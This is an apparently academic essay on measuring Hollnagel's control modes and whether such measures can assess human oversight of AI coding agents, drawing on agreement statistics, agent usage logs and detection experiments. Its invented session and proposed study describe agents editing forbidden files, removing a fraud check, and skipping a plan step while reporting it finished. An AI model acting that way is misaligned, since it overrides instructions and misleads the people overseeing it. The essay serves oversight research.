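When raters code by consensus, they settle their disagreements before anyone counts them, so the final codes don't show how often the raters would have agreed independently. Woltjer and colleagues used discussion to build their scheme for coding layers, which is sensible because arguing over hard cases reveals vague definitions. All three raters had a background in human factors, and two also had one in cognitive systems engineering, so a flight instructor might interpret the same recordings differently.

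### Correcting for chance

Raters sometimes match by chance, especially when they use one or two categories most of the time. In the invented example below, two raters each coded the same 100 intervals.

| Invented data | B: scrambled | B: opportunistic | B: tactical | B: strategic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: scrambled | **6** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A: opportunistic | 4 | **28** | 8 | 0 | 40 |
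| A: tactical | 0 | 8 | **28** | 4 | 40 |
| A: strategic | 0 | 0 | 4 | **6** | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

The raters agree on the 68 intervals along the diagonal. Each calls 40% of the intervals tactical, so if they handed out modes at random in those proportions, both would say "tactical" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the intervals. Doing the same for the other modes brings chance agreement to 34%. Cohen's kappa shows how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

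kappa = (0.68 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.52

Kappa treats every disagreement alike, so mistaking tactical for strategic control costs as much as mistaking scrambled for strategic. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account. Here, 32 intervals are one mode apart and none are further apart, so the average distance is 0.32 modes. Random coding in the same proportions would give an average distance of 0.86:

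weighted kappa = 1 − 0.32 / 0.86 = 0.63

Some researchers square the distances, which gives 0.75 for the same table. The same codes can therefore produce 0.52, 0.63 or 0.75, so a researcher needs to say which version they used. For the two raters who were always one mode apart, kappa is −0.29 and weighted kappa, without squaring, is 0.18, even though their ratings correlate perfectly.

When one mode dominates, kappa can be low despite high agreement, or impossible to calculate. If two raters each call 90 of 100 intervals tactical and the rest opportunistic, and they agree on 90 intervals, chance agreement is already 82% and kappa is only 0.44. The southern fire-service group was tactical throughout its first exercise. If a second evaluator had coded every interval the same way, chance agreement would have been 100% and kappa could not have been calculated. Studies of control modes should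 therefore include the full table of both raters' codes as well as kappa.

### What outsiders can rate in a team

Observers agree more easily on some qualities than on others. Granåsen (2018), in *Towards automated assessment of team performance by mimicking expert observers' ratings*, studied eight three-person teams whose members worked at separate sites and communicated by video, voice and text. In each team, two nursing students advised a military student facing simulated casualties of cyanide, nerve gas or radiation. Each member had an observer on site, who rated the whole team on five-point scales but could directly watch only that member.

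Each team did six tasks, and 46 sessions were usable. One observer left after 19 of them, so Granåsen calculated agreement separately for the sessions before and after the change.

| Quality | First 19 sessions | Last 27 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Effective teamwork | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Clear communication | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Overall performance | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Team coordination | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Evenly distributed workload | 0.69 | 0.63 |
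| Low team stress | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| High team workload | 0.42 | −0.60 |

These figures are intraclass correlations, which compare the differences between sessions with the observers' disagreements about them. The maximum is 1, and a negative value means that the disagreements were larger than the differences. The observers agreed well about communication and coordination, which they could all follow over the shared link, but not about the workload of people they could not see. The tasks were also very similar, so workload may have differed too little between sessions for anyone to rank the sessions reliably.

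The high figures would be lower for a single coder who had to get the level right. Granåsen used a version that ignores constant differences between observers. The two raters who were always one mode apart would score a perfect 1 on it, against 0.62 on the version for single ratings that counts the gap. The figures also describe the average of three observers. The figure for one observer is

average figure / (3 − 2 × average figure)

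For overall performance, this gives 0.65 before the change of observer and 0.57 after it. These figures are the better comparison for the gas-network and fire-service studies, because those studies relied on one coder for nearly everything.

The observers' agreement may also reflect a single overall impression of each team. Their ratings of teamwork, coordination and communication correlated with their overall ratings at 0.93 to 0.95, so they barely distinguished good communication from good performance. Similarly, a coder who thinks a crew looks in control could give it higher scores for planning, evaluation and available time without separate evidence for each.

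For control modes, the results suggest that observers could agree on whether a team asked for information or discussed its options, but agreed less often on whether the team felt it had enough time. This supports the fire-service researchers' decision to ask the team about time.

### Whether self-ratings, observers and logs agree

None of the control-mode studies in the first table compared all three kinds of measure on the same people. Feigh and colleagues compared self-ratings with logs and found that the average time between clicks did not predict control mode. Lindbom and colleagues added an observer's codes to the team's answers without comparing the two.

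Their worked example does allow a very small comparison between the evaluator's coding and the team's questionnaire. In the two five-minute intervals of the plane-crash exercise, the evaluator coded five signs that the questionnaire also covered, and the two sources matched on four. They differed for minutes 30 to 35, when the evaluator saw nobody looking for information but the team answered that it had sought what it needed for the moment. The team was answering for a longer period, so both could have been right.

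The virtual-team experiment came closest to a full comparison, although it measured performance rather than control modes. In a companion paper on the same sessions, Andersson, Rankin and Diptee (2017) compared team members' self-assessments with observers' ratings. Granåsen reports that the two correlated for performance, effectiveness and communication efficiency. These correlations don't rule out that team members consistently rated themselves higher or lower than the observers did.

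The observers' overall ratings correlated with the task score at only 0.51. Granåsen then predicted the ratings from the task score, the number of spoken messages and the time spent talking. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.87, which Granåsen presents as a large improvement on 0.51. But the 0.87 figure excludes 11 of the 46 sessions, and in nine of those the score and the rating conflicted. In the remaining 35 sessions, the task score alone correlated with the ratings at 0.83, so the two measures of talking added little. Granåsen did not test the formula on new sessions but recommends doing so.

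Agreement between methods would be stronger evidence of validity than agreement between two coders, because coders trained with the same manual repeat its mistakes. Disagreement between methods could also be informative. For example, if a log shows that a controller acted two minutes before every conflict, but the controller reports only reacting to conflicts, one of the two measures is not capturing planning.

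### When time is both a sign and a cause

Most coding schemes treat a shortage of time as a sign of less orderly control, which guarantees part of any relation between the two. The fire-service scoring key shows how large this part can be. Two of its nine questionnaire items are about whether the team had enough time and whether it had enough to use suitable procedures. Between minutes 30 and 35 of the plane crash, the northern group scored 0.56 for scrambled control and 0.45 for tactical control. Answering yes to both time items, with nothing else changed, would have swapped these scores and moved the group up two modes. If the two items are left out and the remaining seven keep half the total weight, scrambled and tactical control tie at 0.51. These results are not in the paper but follow from its published answers. A test of whether time pressure lowers the mode would therefore have to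 leave the two items out of the score.

Woltjer and colleagues' explanation of how airline crews reached higher modes has the same problem. They conclude that crews created more time, evaluated events in detail, and relied on plans, experience and predictions. Raters had used these same three parameters to assign the modes, so the conclusion largely restates the coding scheme. Raters could still separately code what some crews did to gain time.

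Some experiments avoid part of this circularity because the researchers control the cause. Feigh and colleagues set the time limit, and Kim and colleagues set the amount of traffic. In both experiments, however, participants rated their own mode knowing how rushed they had been.

### Ratings from one person, and raters who know the result

When the same person reports both a control mode and its supposed cause, anything that affects both answers can make them look related. Suppose a player's mood accounts for 30% of the variation in ratings of mental capacity and 30% of the variation in ratings of control mode. The two ratings would correlate at 0.30 even if capacity had no effect on the mode. Getting the two measures from different sources would help, for instance by asking the player about capacity and having an observer code the mode.

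Observers have a different weakness: they often know how things turned out. In the fire-service study, the evaluator was in the room during the exercises, and the researchers also recorded the teams' discussions as they filled in their joint questionnaires. Someone who has heard a team call an exercise a mess may be quicker to see disorder in the recording.

In the virtual-team study, one observer wrote that a team "got the wrong diagnosis", but the three observers gave that session an average of 3.7 out of 5 for overall performance. Two other teams with the lowest possible task score also received ratings above 3. Granåsen suggests that observers may have been lenient because these were the teams' first attempts. Knowing the result can therefore bias ratings in either direction, since observers may mark a team down for failing or make allowances for it.

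Researchers could reduce this bias by stopping the recording before the final outcome. They could not remove every result, because one sign of control is whether people check what their last action achieved. A coder of the 747 flights would need to see whether the engines stabilised after the crew reduced thrust, but not whether the crew landed safely.

### Modes that may not be equally far apart

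Numbering the modes from 1 to 4 and averaging them assumes that every step is the same size. The theory does not specify the step sizes, and the choice can change how teams rank. Suppose one team is scrambled for half an exercise and strategic for the other half, while a second team is opportunistic throughout. With equal steps, the first team averages 2.5 and the second averages 2. If the step from scrambled to opportunistic is three times as large as the others, the modes become 1, 4, 5 and 6, and the second team ranks higher, with an average of 4 against 3.5.

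Woltjer and colleagues charted the 747 crews by averaging each crew's modes across two activities and drawing cubic curves through nine points. They warn that the chart is only a visualisation, but the curves still suggest a precise relation that nine points can't establish.

The fire-service graphs could also mislead because they plot a tie between two modes halfway between them. The tie between scrambled and tactical control calculated above would appear as opportunistic control, even though opportunistic control scored lower than either.

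Weighted kappa makes a similar assumption because it requires a distance between each pair of modes. Reporting the share of time in each mode avoids this assumption, as do statistical methods that use only the order of the categories.

### Whether control modes are folk models

Even a reliable code might name a concept that explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made this objection to several popular terms in their field, including situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on around you. They called such terms folk models, meaning everyday explanations presented as science. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that they cannot be disproved, and that people easily apply them to situations they were never meant for.

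Dekker and Hollnagel's main example was complacency caused by automation. Suppose a pilot misses a warning and an investigator blames complacency. If the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, the investigator has renamed the event without explaining it. They recommended paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of empirical studies supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these using behaviour, physiology and self-report, and can distinguish them from one another and from performance. For example, a pilot may know exactly where the aircraft is but have no time to avoid a collision. By asking questions during the flight, researchers can measure the pilot's knowledge separately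 instead of inferring it from the outcome, and then test whether it predicts what the pilot does next.

Control modes meet some of Dekker and Hollnagel's demands. Hollnagel defined them as characteristics of performance and broke them down into parameters, and Woltjer and colleagues present his models as an alternative to constructs like workload and situation awareness. But two of the four parameters, subjectively available time and the number of goals, depend on what people feel or intend, so an observer working from a recording has to infer a state of mind.

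The model's prediction about the order of the modes can also be tested, since the gas-network teams could have contradicted it. Claims about performance are harder to disprove. Researchers can attribute a bad result in a high mode to overambition, as in the airline experiment, and a good result by an opportunistic team to a situation that called for quick reactions. Measuring capacity separately, as Kim and colleagues did, makes such explanations easier to test.

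As for overextension, Woltjer and colleagues list army command, ship bridges and the management of chronic disease among the applications of Hollnagel's models. A ship's officer may lose control within minutes, while a patient and a doctor may adjust a treatment over years. "Adequate time" cannot have the same observable signs in both cases, so evidence that coders can recognise tactical control in one setting does not show that they can recognise it in the other.

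Parasuraman and colleagues defended situation awareness and workload by pointing to decades of experiments. The same defence only partly works for control modes, because there are few studies of them and nearly every one uses a different measure. The evidence that control modes are distinct from workload is also mixed. In the airline experiment, mental demand and effort did not help to predict the mode, but in the fuel-tank experiment, the brain signal could have tracked either the mode or workload.

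For now, it is easier to defend using a control mode to summarise behaviour than to explain what caused it. "The crew was scrambled" can reasonably mean that the crew acted without checking the results and had no plan beyond the next step. "The crew mishandled the engines because it was scrambled" is circular if the raters called the crew scrambled because it mishandled the engines. Researchers could support the causal claim by coding the mode during the first half of a task and testing whether it predicts performance in the second half better than workload, time limit and earlier performance do.

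## Whether the measures could assess human oversight of AI agents

No published study seems to have used control modes or control layers to assess people who supervise AI agents. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* uses the contextual control model to describe human skill, and Lundberg and Johansson applied their framework to air traffic and drones. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising coding agents, but used Thomas Sheridan's model of supervisory control. Whether the measures would work therefore has to be inferred from how people supervise agents and what recordings of that supervision would contain.

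### An hour with a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add discount codes to an online shop and supervises it for an hour. The agent reads and edits files, runs tests, and asks permission before some commands. Researchers could record at least six things.

| Record | Possible sign of control mode | Likely control layer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Whether the developer examines a command before allowing it | Tracking or regulating | Speed alone does not show how carefully the developer looked |
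| Reading time | How thoroughly the developer evaluates results | Monitoring | An open file does not prove that anyone is reading it |
| Interruptions | Whether the developer foresaw a problem or reacted to an error | Regulating | The log may not show the reason |
| Corrections | Whether they address a cause or only the latest symptom | Regulating, or monitoring if they change the plan | A short correction may be precise or careless |
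| Changed goals | How many goals the developer has and how far ahead they look | Targeting | The developer may have learned something or lost track |
| Speech | Plans, predictions and the sense of having enough time | Any | Silence says nothing about any of these |

For a person overseeing an AI agent, the targeting layer means deciding what the shop needs and which risks are acceptable. Monitoring means keeping a plan and checking whether the work still follows it, and regulating means giving specific instructions. Tracking means making individual edits and running commands, and the agent does most of it.

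Usage data support this division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This is close to a measure of control layers, but it has only two categories. An AI model classified the decisions from transcripts, so the data omit anything a developer decided without typing it.

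The table below codes an invented session.

| Minutes | What the recording shows | Layer | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The developer writes a plan, lists files the agent must not change, and asks the agent to look for gaps | Targeting and monitoring | Strategic |
| 10–20 | The developer silently approves six commands, each within two seconds | Tracking | Cannot tell |
| 20–25 | The agent edits a forbidden file; the developer stops it and tells it to restore the file | Regulating | Tactical |
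| 25–40 | The agent works; the developer types nothing | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| 40–50 | A test fails; the developer types "fix it" three times without opening the error message | Regulating | Opportunistic |
| 50–60 | The developer compares the changes with the plan, runs the tests, which pass, and accepts the work | Monitoring | Tactical |

A coder could assign a mode to 35 of the 60 minutes, and 25 of those would be tactical or strategic. Suppose that at minute 30 the agent made a mistake that lets a customer use a single-use code twice by placing two orders at once. Neither the plan nor the tests cover simultaneous orders, so the developer accepts the change without noticing the mistake. The session would still look fairly orderly, even though the developer missed its most important problem.

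### What the logs of real users show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how Claude Code users' supervision of the agent changes as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving its actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

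Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. If so, counting approvals would make them look less attentive than beginners, when they had only changed how they oversee the agent. But their higher interruption rate is weak evidence of closer attention, because someone who approves each command can refuse a bad one and so has less need to interrupt. People who kept using the product for 750 sessions may also have already differed at the start from those who stopped sooner.

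The logs do not show how many mistakes the agent made, so an interruption in 9% of turns could mean that users caught nearly all of them or very few.

People's reasons for interrupting an agent are more informative than how often they interrupt. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, which would usually count as regulating. Another 5% changed the requirements, which could count as targeting, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classified the reasons, so a study of control layers would need people to check a sample of its classifications.

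Turn lengths vary too much for any fixed coding interval to suit them all. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. Five-minute intervals could combine several short turns, or split a 45-minute turn into nine parts in which the developer did nothing visible.

Researchers could test a coding scheme on public data before recruiting participants. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 programming sessions from developers who agreed to share them, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines some of this material with another collection, for a total of 20,574 sessions. These logs record prompts and the agent's replies and actions, but not where the developer was looking.

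### Silence and quick approval

Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers think aloud while supervising agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes. The developers then drew diagrams of how they worked. They distinguished monitoring the agent from waiting for it. While waiting, some planned work for another agent, and one watched YouTube. A keyboard log would look the same whether a developer was planning, watching YouTube or reading every line the agent produced.

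The researchers explained Sheridan's model before the developers drew their diagrams, which could have influenced the result. But the model has no waiting stage, so the developers probably did not take the distinction from it.

Developers may also leave an agent alone as part of a plan. In online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, developers wrote that a well-structured plan let them leave an agent running while they managed others. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in 2025 and found that they rarely watched agents in real time. Many divided the work into small tasks beforehand and reviewed the results afterwards. A recording made only while the agent ran would miss most of this supervision.

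The same interviews also showed that developers often treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. A developer who does this may plan carefully and review methodically, yet miss a difference between the plan and the code.

Quick approval, like silence, is ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. But an expert may also approve a harmless command in one second because they recognise it. The average time between clicks did not indicate the control mode in the airline experiment, and average approval time would probably fail for the same reason.

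A better test would compare how the same person responds to different commands. Researchers could place a command that deletes customer records among routine ones. A skilled supervisor should slow down or refuse it, while an inattentive one would approve it as quickly as the rest.

The product's design also limits what a supervisor can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles for users: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer who approves nothing may be doing what the design allows, so researchers should compare control modes only between people in the same role.

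### Careful checks that miss the fault

The best evidence that activity does not always mean effective oversight is an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

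Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced where the others got through.

| Step | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In 37 of the 65 tasks with extra checking, the defect remained at the end. A coder who knew nothing about the defects might well have credited these participants with evaluating the outcome, one of the four parameters of control mode.

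Confidence was no better as a guide. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect. Thoroughness ratings were more informative, averaging 4.14 when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. These ratings were useful mainly when the researchers compared ratings from the same person, as Kim and colleagues did in the air traffic game.

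Tasks in which participants caught the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing, 62% compared with 43%. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people may read and think during these pauses, which would make the pauses a good sign. However, catching a defect also adds time, because the participant has to correct it or wait for the agent to do so. Only the time before the participant recognised the defect could show whether slower people were more likely to find it. Eye movements and smartwatch measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

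The study also gives some reason to think human coding could work. Two coders classified a sample of participants' requests to the agent, such as requests to verify or explain its code. They agreed on 75% of the sample, with a weighted kappa of 0.63. Requests are easier to classify than control modes, but these figures do measure coders' agreement on data from people supervising an agent.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

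Researchers can measure detection directly by planting faults in known places. Stopping a faulty change is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Stopping a sound change is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct rejection. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring AI systems as this kind of detection task.

Accuracy alone can mislead. If one change in ten is faulty, a supervisor who accepts everything is right 90% of the time and catches nothing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that two people can be equally accurate while needing different amounts of evidence before they act. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity (d′), which is how well someone tells faulty work from sound work, from the criterion (c), which is how much evidence they need before rejecting something:

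d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here, z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A rate of 0% or 100% would give an infinite value. For checks with few errors, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of opportunities.

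*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows why the separate counts matter. In an experiment, twelve employees of a technology firm judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Half of its answers were wrong. Participants saw either the original record of the agent's steps or a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They judged the answers correctly 73% of the time with the original display and 77% with the new one.

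| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Hits: wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| False alarms: correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.38 | 2.15 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper does not report the counts, d′ or c, but they can be calculated from its published averages. Participants caught the same number of errors with either display, but with the new one they were more confident about the errors they missed. The whole gain in accuracy and the large rise in d′ came from two fewer false alarms, so anyone who read only the d′ values would wrongly conclude that the new display had made people much better at finding errors.

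How readily a supervisor *should* reject work depends on how common faults are and what mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the best threshold as

β = (share of sound work / share of faulty work) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss).

If one change in 20 is faulty and the second fraction equals 1, β is 19. The supervisor should then reject a change only if the evidence is at least 19 times as likely from a faulty change as from a sound one. Someone who rarely rejects the work of a reliable agent may therefore be acting sensibly. But if hits and misses matter 19 times as much as the other two results, β falls to 1.

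Experiments with many faults may overstate how well people catch faults when they supervise a mostly reliable agent at work. Half the answers were wrong in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, and two thirds of the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study began with defective code. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study suspected a trap after failing a task and checked more thoroughly in the second round. People have less reason to be suspicious of an agent that is mostly reliable.

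### Why a good outcome does not prove control

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, looked for ways to measure whether people really control a robot. They imagined a robot that searches a burning building and makes routine decisions itself, but leaves moral ones to a human operator, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to reach a victim. If the robot wrongly treats a moral decision as routine, it counts as a hit when the operator takes the decision back and a miss when the operator lets the robot continue.

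The researchers did not test this with operators. They discussed it for about an hour and a half with five experts on meaningful human control, who doubted that outcomes alone could show whether an operator had it. An operator in full control can still make a bad decision. The experts thought outcomes over many situations could be indirect evidence, but researchers would also need to know the reasons for those outcomes. For instance, they saw a miss by an overloaded operator as a sign that the operator lacked meaningful control.

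Two of the experts considered hits and misses important but false alarms much less so. That weighting is reasonable when a false alarm only means that a person makes a decision the robot could have made, but it suits coding agents less well. A supervisor who takes back all 50 of an agent's decisions when only five needed attention has a perfect hit rate, but 90% of the interventions were unnecessary. With several agents running, the unnecessary interventions could leave the supervisor no time to examine the five decisions that mattered.

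Verhagen and colleagues proposed pausing a simulation at random moments to ask operators what is happening, then interviewing them afterwards about what they missed. This would help with the silent 15 minutes in the invented coding session. A developer who could say which file the agent was changing had probably been following it, although the pauses might make people watch more closely than usual.

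### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
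- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates automation bias with a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Ordinary coding assistance is not on the list, so Article 14 would not normally apply to the developer in the example.

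Article 14 does not mention control modes or set a minimum detection rate. A tactical rating would be poor evidence of compliance, because it does not show that the person can notice an anomaly. Planted faults test that more directly, and researchers could also time how quickly people stop the system. Since the duty concerns design, the results of many overseers matter more than those of one. If most trained people miss the same fault, the display is a more likely cause than their carelessness.

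### A validation study

To find out whether control modes help assess oversight, researchers need to test whether they predict fault detection better than simpler measures do. Sixty developers could each supervise an agent for two one-hour sessions, working on a copy of a real project so that no fault could reach customers. Each developer would see 40 changes, including eight with planted faults, two for each control layer.

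| Layer | Example of a planted fault |
|---|---|
| Targeting | The agent speeds up the checkout by removing a fraud check that the shop wanted to keep |
| Monitoring | The agent skips a step of the agreed plan and reports it as finished |
| Regulating | The agent edits a file that the developer had told it not to change |
| Tracking | The agent writes a date comparison that lets discount codes work for one day too long |

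Several faults of each kind would be better still. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, success ranged from 8% on one silent defect to 75% on another, so the result from a single fault could depend more on its difficulty than on the supervisor. The order should also vary, because participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, but a fixed order could easily distort the results.

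The researchers would measure expertise beforehand, by asking participants to find bugs without an agent. They should not infer it from the session, as Anthropic's study of expertise did from how precisely people gave directions and what they asked the agent to verify. A coder might use the same signs to assign a control mode, and expertise and mode would then look related because both were judged from the same evidence. That study's strictest measure of success would not replace planted faults, because it counted passing tests as evidence of success, and code with a silent defect can pass tests.

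Software would log approvals, reading time and corrections during the sessions. During a few pauses, participants would rate their control mode, workload and spare mental capacity, and answer questions about what the agent was doing. Each person would think aloud in one session and work silently in the other, to show how much the coding depends on speech.

Two independent coders would then watch clips of the five minutes before each planted fault, mixed with similar clips from before correct changes. Each clip would end before the change appeared. The coders would not know which changes were faulty, whether the participant caught them, how participants had rated themselves, or what the other coder had chosen. They could also answer "cannot tell." The researchers would publish the full table of both coders' choices and a chance-corrected measure of agreement. If the coders could not tell the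 mode in half the clips, that would be an important result.

The main test could use this model:

log-odds of catching a fault = constant + effect of mode + b × workload + c × expertise + difficulty of the fault + the person's usual level

Log-odds express a probability in a form that suits a yes-or-no result. The model would estimate a separate effect for each mode, so it would not assume that the four modes are equally far apart. If adding the mode did not improve predictions for developers whose data was not used to fit the model, the coding would add nothing useful beyond workload and expertise. The same test on the sound changes would show whether people in higher modes were better at spotting faults or just rejected more work.

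Sixty people who each faced eight faults would provide 480 chances to catch one. If the coders rated half of those clips tactical and half opportunistic, the margin of error on the difference in detection rates would be about nine percentage points if the results were independent, and somewhat larger because each person contributes eight of them. The study could therefore detect a rise from 40% to 55%, but probably not one from 40% to 45%.

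Even a clear relation between mode ratings and faults caught could have another cause, such as interest in the task. The researchers could therefore randomly assign half the participants to write a plan before the agent starts, while the others begin immediately. If the planners received higher mode ratings but caught no more faults than the others, that would be a strong reason not to use the control mode as a measure of oversight.
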